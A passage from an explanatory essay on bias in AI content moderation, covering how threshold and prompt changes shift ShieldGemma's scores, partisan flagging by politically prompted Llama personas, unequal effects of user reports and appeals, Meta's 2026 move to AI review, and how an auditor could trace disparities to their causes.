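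ShieldGemma's scores fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. To distinguish the two uses better, it would have to lower only the scores for reclaimed posts. Suppose a reclaimed post originally scored 0.60 and a derogatory one 0.55. After these average falls, they would score 0.47 and 0.49, so with a threshold of 0.5, ShieldGemma would now correctly accept the reclaimed post but wrongly accept the derogatory one.

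F1 can rise anyway, because ShieldGemma had been over-flagging and most of the posts were reclaimed. A system that labeled every post as reclaimed would have an F1 of about 0.74 on this dataset, higher than ShieldGemma's improved result, even though it could not tell reclaimed posts from the rest. Lowering every score by 0.1 has the same effect as raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, so the new policy sentence acted partly like a higher threshold.

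On average, scores fell more for reclaimed posts than for derogatory ones, but this was not true of every slur. For the n-word, scores fell by 0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for derogatory ones. For the b-word, they fell by 0.02 for reclaimed posts and 0.05 for derogatory ones, so the change favoured derogatory posts. The larger average fall for reclaimed posts might suggest some improvement in distinguishing the two, but comparing AUC before and after the change would be a better test, because AUC does not change when every score falls by the same amount.

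GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 date from 2024, and newer models may make better use of definitions. Platforms can also give models other kinds of context. In *Mod-Guide* (Das, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 22 members of Bangladesh's Hindu and Chakma minorities helped collect 132 examples of culturally insensitive speech and explained why each was hurtful. The researchers' system finds relevant explanations and adds them to GPT-4's prompt.

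These explanations significantly changed how GPT-4 interpreted harmful speech. In a 15-person study, participants of different ethnicities also disagreed about how useful its feedback was. But the system writes feedback for users and does not decide whether to remove posts, so the effect on false positives is unknown.

### One model, different political personas

A prompt can also create a disparity by giving the model a role. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six models answer a political questionnaire as each of 200,000 invented people. For each model, they selected 400 personas with extreme political positions, then asked the model to judge the same posts or memes while playing each one.

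On 10,000 statements, Llama 3.1 70B was about equally accurate with authoritarian right-wing personas (78.9%) and libertarian left-wing ones (77.9%). But with the left-wing personas it flagged 36.7% of the statements, compared with 31.5% with the right-wing ones, a difference of about 520 statements. It caught more hate speech with the left-wing personas but also wrongly flagged more statements that weren't hateful, and these effects largely cancelled out in the accuracy figure.

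The researchers also used 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups. Annotators had labelled all of them hateful, so every post a model accepted counts as missed abuse. The table shows the share of these posts that each of two versions of Llama 3.1 flagged.

| Target of the post | 8B, left-wing personas | 8B, right-wing personas | 70B, left-wing personas | 70B, right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
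| Liberals | 66.4% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Democrats | 54.8% | 41.5% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Conservatives | 56.2% | 42.0% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Republicans | 51.2% | 40.6% | 55.5% | 68.0% |

In the smaller model, left-wing personas flagged more attacks on every group, similar to the effect of lowering the threshold. In the larger model, each side's personas flagged more attacks on their own side. A change of threshold cannot explain this, because it would move all the rates in the same direction. Qwen2.5-32B showed the same partisan pattern, but so few models provide only limited evidence that larger models are generally more partisan.

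The weights were the same for every persona, so the prompt must have caused the differences. Training still matters because it taught the model how left-wing and right-wing people might judge such posts. The prompt determines which of these learned patterns the model uses.

According to the University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026), one of the researchers, Gianluca Demartini, sees a risk that models used for moderation will lean towards certain political perspectives. The experiment shows that giving a model a persona can produce such a lean. It is weaker evidence about ordinary moderation, because a platform has little reason to give its system an extreme political identity. The published results for the political posts also include no comparison without a persona.

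### Who gets reported and who appeals

A platform may check some posts only after another user reports them. In that case, even a detector that makes the same share of mistakes for every group can produce unequal outcomes. The share of a group's harmless posts that the platform removes and never restores is:

Share reported × share of reported posts wrongly removed × share of wrongful removals not restored

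Suppose three groups each publish 100,000 harmless posts, and people report posts by groups A and C four times as often as posts by group B. Suppose also that appeals restore half of the wrongly removed posts from A and C and a fifth of those from B.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts reported | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of these wrongly removed | 5% | 5% | 2% |
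| Posts wrongly removed | 200 | 50 | 80 |
| Posts restored after appeal | 100 | 10 | 40 |
| Posts permanently lost | 100 | 40 | 40 |

Group A loses 2.5 times as many harmless posts as group B, although the detector is equally accurate on the reported posts from both. Groups B and C lose the same number, but the detector is 2.5 times as likely to misjudge a reported post from B as one from C. Comparing outcomes alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the model is biased.

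Reporting rates could differ for many reasons. For example, people may organise to report an activist they dislike, or a group may post more often where hostile strangers will see it. Abuse can also go unreported when only people who agree with it see it. There is little public data on which groups' posts attract reports or which users appeal, so the size of these effects on real platforms is unclear.

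User reports have mattered more on Meta's platforms since January 2025, when the company said it would wait for a report before acting on less severe violations. Meta (2026) describes its proactive enforcement as focused on illegal content and the most severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and scams. If a hateful post falls outside that focus, its removal may depend on whether someone sees and reports it.

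The right to appeal can also depend on the penalty. According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* (2025), users could ask the Board to review decisions about particular posts but not penalties against their accounts, though the Board planned a 2026 pilot to review those too. If one group's members lose accounts more often and another's lose individual posts, such a restriction gives the first group less chance to correct mistakes.

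Platforms may also enforce their rules differently depending on who is posting. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, says that platforms act inconsistently against accounts with large followings that repeatedly post hateful content. It also documents coded abuse, such as the use of a juice box emoji to refer to Jews because "juice" sounds similar. A model that does not recognise the code will miss the abuse, but even if the model flags it, a platform that is reluctant to punish a popular account may leave it up. An audit that sends only text to the model cannot detect this leniency towards popular accounts.

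### Meta's move to AI review

Meta announced in March 2026 that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement and rely less on outside contractors. By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), which cites Axios.

Replacing people with software could reduce some disparities. Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with its previous coverage of about 80 languages. Wider coverage could help prevent gaps like the one in 2021, when Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Human reviewers also make biased judgments, as the research on African American English shows.

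With fewer human reviewers, fewer people can notice when a model has misclassified a joke or a reclaimed slur. ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* calls human moderators vital for understanding context but acknowledges that their work is expensive, hard to scale and often psychologically harmful. A former Meta trainer quoted in Burne's *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe* (2026) also considers human reviewers essential. Chance and Chang recommend sending posts to human reviewers when the meaning depends on who is speaking.

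Human reviewers disagree, so a wrongly flagged post has some chance of reaching someone who understands it. A single model is likely to repeat a mistake on every similar post, and if it also handles appeals, it may uphold its original decision. Meta says people will continue to play a key role in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. It does not say whether a person will review every appeal about an individual post.

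Meta's published test results do not show how different groups will fare. In one early test, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human review teams and reduced the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. This could benefit transgender users, who told Haimson and colleagues that platforms often misclassified their posts as adult content. But the overall rate could also fall without any improvement for them. Suppose the old system made 1,000 mistakes, 100 of them about a small group's posts. If the new one makes 400 mistakes on the same posts and 100 still concern that group, total mistakes have fallen by 60%, but the group's share of them has risen from 10% to 25%.

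The Oversight Board's co-chairs welcomed the potential benefits of Meta's plan but warned about bias and AI's difficulty with sarcasm, humour and coded language. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues call for regular audits based on the systems' actual performance. They also want Meta to publish test results showing how its models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

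In October 2026, the Oversight Board opened a public consultation on how companies should use language models for moderation. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks for advice on preventing bias, sending difficult cases to people, handling appeals and auditing the systems. The Board will also draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system, which other researchers do not have.

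### Tracing a disparity to its cause

With that kind of access, an auditor could test each cause separately. The auditor would first draw a random sample of all posts, including ones nobody reported, and ask people who understand the relevant communities to label them. The auditor could then rerun the system with one change at a time, such as a different threshold or a revised sentence in the policy. Comparing the random sample with reported posts would show how much of the disparity comes from reporting, and sending a random selection of the model's decisions to human reviewers would show what automation has changed.

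The auditor would also need records of the original score, the version of the prompt, any user report and the result of any appeal. Without these, it can be hard to tell whether a disparity comes from user reports or from the model. If a group loses more harmless posts because strangers keep reporting them, the platform should change how it handles reports. If the model gives that group's harmless posts higher scores under every reasonable version of the prompt, the problem is more likely to be in the model, and the next step is to examine its training.
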